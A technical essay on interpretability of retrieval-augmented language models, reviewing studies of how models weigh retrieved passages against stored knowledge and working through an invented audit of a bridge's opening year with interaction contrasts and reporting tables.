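This affects any attempt to fill the left-hand column of the two-by-two table by disabling components. The model did not favour the correct answer to begin with, so the suppression cannot have removed a memory of it. The four perplexities give a contrast of about −0.37 in log-probability per token, which therefore does not reflect a stored fact, even though it looks like mild redundancy.

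### When a passage displaces recall

Two studies from 2024, both using models that are now old, found that models draw less on stored facts when a passage gives the answer. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2 7B and Phi-2 in *From RAGs to rich parameters*. They corrupted parts of the prompt so that the model no longer gave the answer, then restored one component's normal output and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. In Llama-2, restoring the feed-forward output at the last token of the question's subject brought back 0.2 on average without a passage, but only 0.0375 with one.

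That fivefold drop comes from only 50 prompts, although *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a similar reduction on more than 1,200. A more serious problem is that Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when the prompt had no passage, but corrupted both the subject and the entire passage when it had one. Restoring a single component therefore had to undo more corruption when there was a passage, which could explain some of the drop.

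They also blocked attention from the last token to other tokens while a passage was present. Blocking attention to the question's subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer in the passage lowered it by about 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. They conclude that the models rely mainly on the passage. But most of the probability remained after either block, as one would expect if the passage and memory were each enough to produce the answer. They did not test this by blocking both at once.

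Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, examined when a model copies at all. Their model, confusingly also named Atlas, was built for RAG and trained together with its search system. They kept only questions that it could answer both with and without the passage, then replaced the correct answer in the passage with a false one. Their examples show how it answered when asked for the capital of Sweden:

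| What the context claimed about Milan | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| It had been famous in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| It had been famous since 1634, with no country named | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| It became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

The model copied "Milan" only when the sentence also mentioned Sweden. According to Farahani and Johansson, the model first evaluates whether the context is relevant, then copies from it if so. Recall and copying may well be separate processes, but the relevance evaluation links them by determining how much each affects the answer. The effect of "Milan" on the answer therefore varies, even within one model.

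In a follow-up, *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) show that they can control this link directly. They compared the residual stream at the false answer in relevant and irrelevant sentences, and averaged the difference over 7,642 examples. They then added 30 times this average difference at the false answer in new prompts. Gemma2-2B had almost always copied the false answer, but after this change it correctly answered up to 66% of the PopQA questions. A smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, reached only 25%.

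Making the models copy from the context was easier than restoring recall. It needed a multiplier of only 3, in the opposite direction, and worked at several places in the prompt. Restoring recall worked only at the false answer and made the text less fluent. Adjusting one quantity therefore changes whether the models answer from context or memory when the two disagree, but the experiment did not test whether the same quantity matters when the answer needs both.

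### Heads whose role depends on the passage

Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some attention heads promote only memorised answers and others promote only answers from the context. They called these memory heads and context heads. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), Li, Chen and Tong tested whether heads keep these roles when the passage changes.

They asked Gemma-2b for the capitals of countries. Some prompts contained one sentence with a false answer, and others contained a coherent paragraph arguing for it. They disabled heads one at a time and measured the change in the probability of each answer. These are the four heads whose removal most increased the false answer when the prompt contained one false sentence:

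| Change in probability after removal | Head in layer 8 | Head in layer 15 | Head in layer 9 | Head in layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence: passage's answer | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| One sentence: memorised answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Paragraph: passage's answer | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Paragraph: memorised answer | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

When the prompt contained one false sentence, removing any of the four heads made the memorised answer less likely, so all four promoted that answer. With a paragraph, the heads in layers 9 and 13 promoted the passage's answer instead. The paper calls all four "context heads", apparently because removing them at first helped the context. The choice of scale affects the size of each change but is less likely to explain a reversal in direction. If Li and colleagues had labelled the heads by their effect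 on single-sentence prompts, the labels would have been wrong for half of them on paragraph prompts.

Li and colleagues also disabled several heads together, choosing heads whose individual removal made the memorised answer more likely. On prompts with a false paragraph, the probability of the memorised answer was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 without the most effective head, 0.24 without the most effective three and only 0.14 without the most effective ten. They think that removing one head changes the input to later heads, which then behave differently.

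Removing ten heads might also simply damage the model. The JuICE method helps decide between these explanations. It runs the model once to save the chosen heads' normal outputs, then again while adding scaled copies of those outputs. The adjustments in the second run therefore don't depend on how the heads respond to one another's changes. On six sets of factual questions with false paragraphs, the original Gemma-2b was correct 0.2% of the time. A one-run version of JuICE raised this to 52.7%, and the full method to 73.4%. Changes in the heads' inputs are therefore probably a large part of the explanation.

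JuICE's success also counts against the view that every head changes its role. The method uses only heads that have the desired effect both with and without false passages, and there were enough of them for it to work. But an investigator would have to check that these heads have the same effect with the passages under study.

Li and colleagues use a tiny transformer, with two layers and one head in each, to explain how a single head could draw on both context and memory. The transformer must learn two tasks: recalling a stored fact about a subject, and repeating the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second head uses this record to find the token to repeat, and it can also find the subject and output the stored fact.

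If the prompt contains both the subject and the repeated trigger, the second head promotes both answers, and the model gives the stronger one. Without the first head, the second cannot find the token to repeat and only recalls the fact. An investigator who saw copying dominate might label both heads as context heads and disable them to bring out the memorised answer. This would fail, because the second head also recalls that answer. Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training produces a head that both copies and recalls.

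### Two directions instead of one

Even if heads mix the sources, the residual stream might still represent them separately. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, prove that a single direction in the residual stream cannot describe how a model draws on context and memory when it uses both. Minder and colleagues had used such a direction to describe the choice between the two, treating them as opposite ends of a scale.

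Let c be the contribution of context and p that of parametric knowledge. Measuring along one direction gives a single number,

score = a × c + b × p,

where a and b depend on the direction. If a is 1 and b is −1, a token with c = 5 and p = 5 scores 0, and so does a token with c = 1 and p = 1. One equation can't determine two unknowns, so heavy use of both sources looks the same as light use of both.

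Islam and colleagues therefore use two perpendicular directions. To find them, they run the model on the same question and passage with different instructions: to ignore the context, to use only the context, or to consider it. They then learn a memory direction such that, if they replace the part of the residual stream along it with the corresponding part from the "ignore" run, the model gives its closed-book answer. They learn the context direction in the same way from the "only context" run. If h is a token's list of numbers in the residual stream, and u_c and u_p are the two directions, then

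c = |u_c · h| and p = |u_p · h|

context share = c / (c + p) and memory share = p / (c + p).

The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets. Answers aligned more with the context direction when passage and memory conflicted, and more with the memory direction when the two agreed. In 83–96% of cases, setting c and p by hand reproduced the answer the model gave under explicit instructions, so the directions affect the model's behaviour.

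The link to false statements is weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B's responses, the average memory share was 0.54 for responses with unsupported statements and 0.51 for the others. Islam and colleagues regenerated 450 responses, 243 of which had originally contained unsupported statements. This number fell to 202 when they adjusted the memory value and to 221 when they adjusted the context value. They report p-values of below 0.0001 and 0.048, but treating the original and regenerated responses as independent samples would give about 0.007 and 0.15.

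They also report that two directions capture essentially all the variance in the residual stream at the answer. Their formula overstates that share because it uses the fourth power of the spread in each direction, whereas variance depends on the square. If the spreads in three directions were 4, 2 and 1, the first two would account for 95% of the variance, but their formula would give 99.6%.

Converting c and p to shares of their total makes it impossible to distinguish using both context and memory from using neither. For example, c = p = 5 and c = p = 1 both give 50% context and 50% memory. Because the shares always add up to one, they amount to a single number, which loses the information the second direction added. For one-token answers, Islam and colleagues report c and p themselves, which is more informative.

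The values of c and p also don't show what caused them. Take the kings of Nepal again, with invented values:

| | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | c = 0, p = 0 | c = 0, p = 1 |
| Passage present | c = 1, p = 0 | c = 1, p = 6 |

With the passage and the fact both present, the memory share is 6/7, or 86%. This may be a fair description of the model's state, since the name did come from the weights. But p falls from 6 to 1 when the passage is deleted, so most of the "memory" value depends on the passage. The contrast in p across the four conditions is 6 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 5. Two coordinates can therefore contain an interaction, but finding it requires measuring them in all four conditions. Islam and colleagues include questions that need both sources, but they measure c and p only with the passage present and leave nonlinear interactions for others to study.

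### Why adding up components does not separate the sources

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall facts by adding up the results of several mechanisms. The researchers mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in. Each component of the model adds its output to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of that stream, apart from a rescaling step. The researchers could therefore use direct logit attribution to split the logit of "Italy" into a contribution from each component.

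Some heads attended to the subject and promoted facts about it, including "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to the word "country" and promoted many countries, whatever the subject. A third group did both. The feed-forward layers also promoted many countries. Each mechanism alone was unreliable, but together they favoured "Italy". Some of the mechanisms seem largely independent. For example, one head promoted "basketball" whenever the prompt mentioned Michael Jordan, even if the prompt asked for his country.

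It would be tempting to sort these contributions into context and memory and report two totals. But heads that attend to "country" get the names of the countries from their weights, so where a head looks does not show where its information comes from. These prompts also contained no retrieved passages. And even if the components add exactly, the two sources need not, because each component's contribution can depend on both. If C is the passage, K the stored fact and m₁, m₂ and so on the contributions of the components, then

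logit = m₁(C, K) + m₂(C, K) + …

The logit's interaction contrast is the sum of the components' interaction contrasts, so it is zero only if every component's contrast is zero or the contrasts cancel out.

A feed-forward layer can combine context and memory by itself. Huang and colleagues explain that each neuron compares the residual stream with a pattern stored in the weights, and the strength of the match determines how much of a second stored pattern the neuron adds. Both patterns are fixed during training, but the retrieved passage affects how strongly the first one matches.

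Suppose a neuron responds only to the extent that its input exceeds 1. A question about the tenth king of Nepal provides an input of 0.7, and a list of the first nine kings adds 0.8. The neuron is then silent without the list and has an activation of 0.5 with it. If the weights encode the fact, each unit of activation adds 10 to the logit of "Birendra". The neuron's contribution is therefore:

| | Fact not encoded | Fact encoded |
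|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | 0 | 0 |
| Passage present | 0 | 5 |

The contrast is 5, and direct logit attribution would correctly assign all of it to the feed-forward layer. A researcher would probably label this contribution "memory", but deleting the list would remove it entirely.

Attention can produce the opposite result because a head's attention weights always add up to one. In the tiny transformer of Li and colleagues, suppose the second head gives all its attention to the subject when there is no passage, and so adds 10 to the logit of the memorised answer. If a passage contains a token that receives e times as much attention as the subject (about 2.7 times), the subject's share falls to 1/(1 + e), or 27%, and the head adds only 2.7 to the logit. In a model without the fact, the head adds nothing with or without the passage, so the contrast is 2.7 − 0 − 10 + 0 = −7.3. The passage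 has suppressed the memorised answer, even though the head's output is an exact sum of what it takes from each token.

Chughtai and colleagues found signs of such dependence even in their short prompts. Some subject heads' attention depended on what the prompt asked, and information about the subject had moved to other words before later heads read it. They warn that tracing contributions back to particular tokens may therefore mislead in longer prompts, and retrieved passages make prompts much longer. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out a similar limit to knowing where the weights store a fact, which does not explain how the model accesses the fact when given a question, the step a cue would change.

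Most of these experiments used passages that state an answer, true or false, so they are weak evidence about passages that only cue one. Patching could test a cue directly. An investigator would run the question about the tenth king with the list of nine, save the outputs of the parametric heads and feed-forward layers at the last token, and insert them into a run with filler of the same length. If "Birendra" became much more likely, the list would be working at least partly through those components. The investigator would still need a matched model that lacks the fact to show that the saved outputs contained a recalled name and not a hint from the list.

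## A worked audit of one answer

Suppose that a company runs a RAG system on a model it has fine-tuned. A user asks when the Marsh Lane bridge opened, and the system answers 1931. Two of the retrieved passages look relevant. P1 describes how a contractor's bankruptcy delayed the work and names the mayor who opened the bridge, but gives no dates. P2 states that the bridge opened in 1931. The fine-tuning articles gave the same year, so the weights may hold it too. (The bridge and all the figures for it are invented.)

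To find out what the stored year does, the company trains a second copy of the model on the same articles with the opening year deleted. K is 1 for the copy that has the fact and 0 for the other. An investigator then runs both copies with every combination of the two passages and records how probable "1931" is:

| Passages in the prompt | K = 1: logit | K = 1: probability | K = 0: logit | K = 0: probability |
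|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 | −5 | 0.007 |
| P1 only | 1.5 | 0.818 | −4.5 | 0.011 |
| P2 only | 1.5 | 0.818 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Both | 3 | 0.953 | 1.5 | 0.818 |

### Four steps

Step 1 uses only the copy that gave the answer, K = 1. A linear surrogate fitted to its four logits, without the LASSO penalty, is

g = −2.25 + 3.0x₁ + 3.0x₂.

Both passages score 3.0, although only P2 contains the year. Each prediction is off by 0.75, so R-squared is 1 − 2.25/20.25, or about 0.89, and most people would accept the fit. Leave-one-out also fails to distinguish the passages, because removing either one from the full prompt lowers the logit by 1.5.

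Step 2 adds the interaction between the passages, which is 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 + (−3) = −3. The surrogate becomes

g = −3 + 4.5x₁ + 4.5x₂ − 3x₁x₂

and reproduces all four logits exactly. The passages still look alike. The negative interaction shows that they overlap, and the natural explanation is that P1 also contains the year in some form. Nothing in the K = 1 results contradicts this, since a second passage stating the year could have produced the same four numbers.

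Step 3 brings in the K = 0 copy. With the other passage absent, P1 now adds only 0.5 to the logit, while P2 adds 6. P2 therefore supplies the year, and P1 mostly depends on the model having memorised it. (The remaining 0.5 might come from the model estimating the date from the mayor's term of office.) The contrasts with K are

P1: 4.5 − 0.5 = +4

P2: 4.5 − 6 = −1.5.

Step 4 repeats the comparison with the other passage present. When P2 is in the prompt, P1 adds 1.5 to the logit if K = 1 and 0.5 if K = 0, so its contrast with K falls from +4 to +1. Adding P1 to the prompt changes P2's contrast with K from −1.5 to −4.5. Both contrasts change by −3, which is the three-way interaction. In the K = 0 copy, the effects of the passages add up, so the overlap found in step 2 exists only because the model has memorised the year. The passages overlap because P1 helps the model recall the year from its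 weights and P2 also contains the year.

Doing the steps in this order saves money, because steps 1 and 2 need only the deployed model and, with a long context, show which few passages to take into the more expensive steps. An investigator who can afford only to run ContextCite on each copy would get scores of 3.0 for P1 and 3.0 for P2 with K = 1, and 0.5 and 6.0 with K = 0. The differences, +2.5 for P1 and −3.0 for P2, each equal the average of that passage's two contrasts.

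Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) made this kind of comparison in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They fine-tuned three models on one collection of documents, then paired each question with three passages from that collection and three from another they had not trained the models on. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and a third method that removes text tended to be lower, as expected from redundancy. Agreement between the passage rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the top ranks most weight. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3 by the same formula.

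Trinh and colleagues treat unstable rankings as a fault in the methods, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after fine-tuning. But if a method measures causes, its ranking should sometimes change. In the bridge example, P1 has more influence on the model that knows the year. Running each method twice on the same model would also help, since ContextCite's random ablations can change the order even when the model stays the same.

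They also tried to use the scores to label each passage as context or memory. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The correct label depended on which collection the passage came from, which isn't necessarily the source the model used.

### When nobody can switch K

Most investigators have only the model that gave the answer, so the K = 0 columns are empty. Four tests can narrow down the explanations.

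Closed-book sampling takes the least work. If the model gives "1931" with probability 0.047, a set of eight answers, the number Calderon and colleagues used, would include it only about a third of the time. A hundred answers would include it about five times, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. That result would show that the model does not usually give this answer without the passages. It would not settle whether the weights store the year, because a model that knew only the decade would guess correctly about 10% of the time.

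For the substitution test, the investigator changes the year in P2 to 1934. Suppose the model then usually answers 1934. This rules out memory that overrides the passage. Suppose also that the model still answers 1931 when P2 is removed and P1 remains. The model therefore does not need P2 to produce 1931, but the test does not show whether it gets the year from its weights or from a hint in P1.

Abbas and colleagues measured how much two known problems with this test affect its results. Leaving the original value in the passages' titles roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. Implausible replacements also raised that share. Qwen2.5-7B gave the original value in 4.6% of cases when the researchers shifted dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they shifted dates by 120 to 200 years.

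Between 19% and 24% of answers gave neither the old value nor the new one. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both and objected that the passage seemed wrong. An investigator should therefore count four outcomes: the old year, the new year, both and neither.

As a filler control, the investigator leaves out P2 and replaces P1 with meaningless text of the same length. If the probability of "1931" stays near 0.05, the extra computation does not explain the rise to 0.82. The investigator can also delete the mayor's name from P1. If the probability stays high, the model probably isn't working out the date from the mayor's term, although P1 may contain some other clue.

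The last test uses similar facts that the model has not memorised, such as the opening years of bridges completed after its training cutoff. Suppose comparable accounts of 40 such bridges raise the logit of the correct year by 0.4 on average, against 4.5 for Marsh Lane. The gap would make it unlikely that accounts of construction generally reveal the opening year. Comparing the 40 bridges with several familiar ones would be better than using Marsh Lane alone, since it may be unusual.

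Even with two large groups, the result would be effect modification rather than interaction in the strict sense. *On the distinction between interaction and effect modification* (2009) defines interaction by the effects of two interventions, and effect modification by how the effect of one intervention varies between groups. Here the investigator changes only the passage, so the comparison can show that the passage helps more with known bridges, but not that the stored year is the reason.

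If all four tests come out this way, cueing is the best explanation for P1. The size of its contrast with K is unknown, because nobody has measured how P1 would affect this model without the stored year. It is also unknown how much P2 and the weights each matter in the original prompt. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the model's internal states with and without the passage, but even this does not establish the source of an individual answer.

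### What to report

Epidemiologists have had to agree on how to present such results. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, found that papers often give too little information for readers to judge an interaction, and provide template tables. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007), in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, ask for numbers of participants and estimates with measures of uncertainty, and consider it not enough to report only whether an association is significant.

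An audit report can follow the same principles. It should give the exact prompt, the answer and the rule for recognising it, the model version, and how the investigator varied K. Next come all the measured cells, as in the table at the start of this section, with the number of answers sampled in each. The effects and interactions follow, on two scales. For the bridge, with 1,000 answers per cell and approximate 95% intervals, they would be:

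| Quantity | Logits | Probability | With only the K = 1 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of P1 alone, K = 1 | +4.5 ± 0.3 | +0.77 ± 0.03 | Same |
| Effect of P2 alone, K = 1 | +4.5 ± 0.3 | +0.77 ± 0.03 | Same |
| P1 with P2, K = 1 | −3.0 ± 0.5 | −0.64 ± 0.04 | Same |
| P1 with K, P2 absent | +4.0 ± 1.0 | +0.77 ± 0.03 | Not identified |
| P1 with K, P2 present | +1.0 ± 0.4 | +0.05 ± 0.05 | Not identified |
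| P2 with K, P1 absent | −1.5 ± 0.8 | +0.05 ± 0.04 | Not identified |
| P2 with K, P1 present | −4.5 ± 0.7 | −0.67 ± 0.04 | Not identified |
| P1, P2 and K together | −3.0 ± 1.1 | −0.72 ± 0.05 | Not identified |

"Not identified" means a cell needed for the calculation is missing. Writing zero or leaving out the row would suggest that the investigator had looked for the interaction and found none.

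When P1 is absent, the contrast of P2 with K is negative in logits and positive in probability, so reporting only one scale would mislead. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of randomised trials in medicine, found that over 80% reported such contrasts only on a relative scale.

The audit keeps the interactions in their own rows instead of dividing them between the factors. Dividing them by applying the Shapley rule to the logits would give P1 19% of the total rise, P2 53% and the stored fact 28%. These figures would not show that P1 has almost no effect in a model that lacks the stored fact.

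The intervals cover only the chance variation in sampled answers. Using token probabilities instead removes that variation, but small changes to the prompt can still affect the results. The investigator can measure this effect by repeating the measurements with the question reworded and the passages reordered. The report should also include the control question about another bridge that both copies know, which checks for side effects of training.

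### From findings to decisions

The same eight cells show what each possible change would do to the answer:

| Change | Probability of "1931" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| Delete P1 | 0.82 |
| Delete P2 | 0.82 |
| Remove the year from the weights | 0.82 |
| Delete P1 and remove the year from the weights | 0.73 |
| Delete both passages | 0.05 |
| Delete P2 and remove the year from the weights | 0.01 |

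If 1931 is wrong, no single removal fixes the answer. If we delete P2, P1 still cues the error stored in the model's weights. If we remove the error from the weights instead, the model can still get it from P2.

Correcting P2 will probably work better than deleting it, because the corrected passage gives the model another year to follow. The substitution test also tests this repair if the investigator inserts the correct year. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, six models kept the original value in only 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided. But the error stays in the weights, and the model would still repeat it if a prompt contained P1 without P2.

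If 1931 is right, the system should cite P2, which states the year and makes the answer more likely in the actual prompt. It should not cite P1, even though the two passages have the same score. Software that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim may miss a bad citation. In the substitution experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, none of the passages cited for claims from memory contained the claimed value, yet the checking model gave those claims a higher average support score (0.329) than claims from the context (0.214).

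A developer might prefer to flag answers that seem to come from memory. If missing such an answer is c times as bad as raising a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds 1/(1 + c). If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is one half, and the best detector that Abbas and colleagues tested reached 0.45.

Removing the fact from the weights makes sense if the error must not reappear in other prompts, or if the fact is private. Afterwards, the investigator should repeat the P1-only prompt, because even before the removal a closed-book test would have produced "1931" only 5% of the time. *Leak@k* criticises evaluations that always take the model's most probable next token, since repeated sampling may recover what they miss. But sampling needs a baseline, because with P1 in the prompt, even the copy that never learned the year would have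 about a 67% chance of giving it at least once in 100 answers.

This check needs more than one cue. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) finds that what survives unlearning depends on how closely the contents of the prompt are connected in the source text. Close connections protected facts from one unlearning method but made them more likely to be forgotten under another. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that a model may work out a deleted fact from related ones, such as the mayor's term of office. The P2-only prompt needs checking too, because the model should still be able to read the year in a passage. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) examines whether unlearning damages this ability.

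| Finding | If the answer is wrong | If the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supplies it | Correct or delete the passage | Cite the passage |
| The passage only cues it | Add a passage with the correct answer, or remove the stored error | Find a passage that states it and cite that |
| Passage and weights each suffice | Correct the passage, and remove the stored error if it matters in other prompts | Cite the passage, without claiming that the model needed it |
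| Interaction with memory not identified | Try the planned repair on the actual prompt | Cite a passage that states it, without claiming to know the source |

### Common errors

Asking the model where its answer came from takes only one more prompt, but the reply may not reflect how the model reached the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers "Paris" to a question about France's capital, both when the document supports the answer and when it is irrelevant. The model attributes the answer to the context in the first case and to its own knowledge in the second. It may be rereading the document when asked, or checking whether the answer fits what it knows. Either would produce a plausible report without any record of how the answer was produced. For the bridge, a model that reread P2 would name the context, and its report would not show what role P1 or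 the weights played.

Other errors are visible in the way a report presents its evidence:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Treating a high score as proof that a passage states the answer | A top-ranked passage does not contain the answer |
| Concluding from small single removals that no passage matters | Nobody removed the top passages together |
| Treating a good fit as evidence that memory played no part | Every ablation used the same model |
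| Treating a closed-book failure as missing knowledge | Nobody tried a cue |
| Mistaking copied text for memory | The original answer remains in a title, another passage or the question |
| Treating one contrast as a fixed property of a passage | The report does not say what else was in the prompt |
| Dividing up an interaction | Shares for context and memory add up to 100%, with no separate row for their joint effect |
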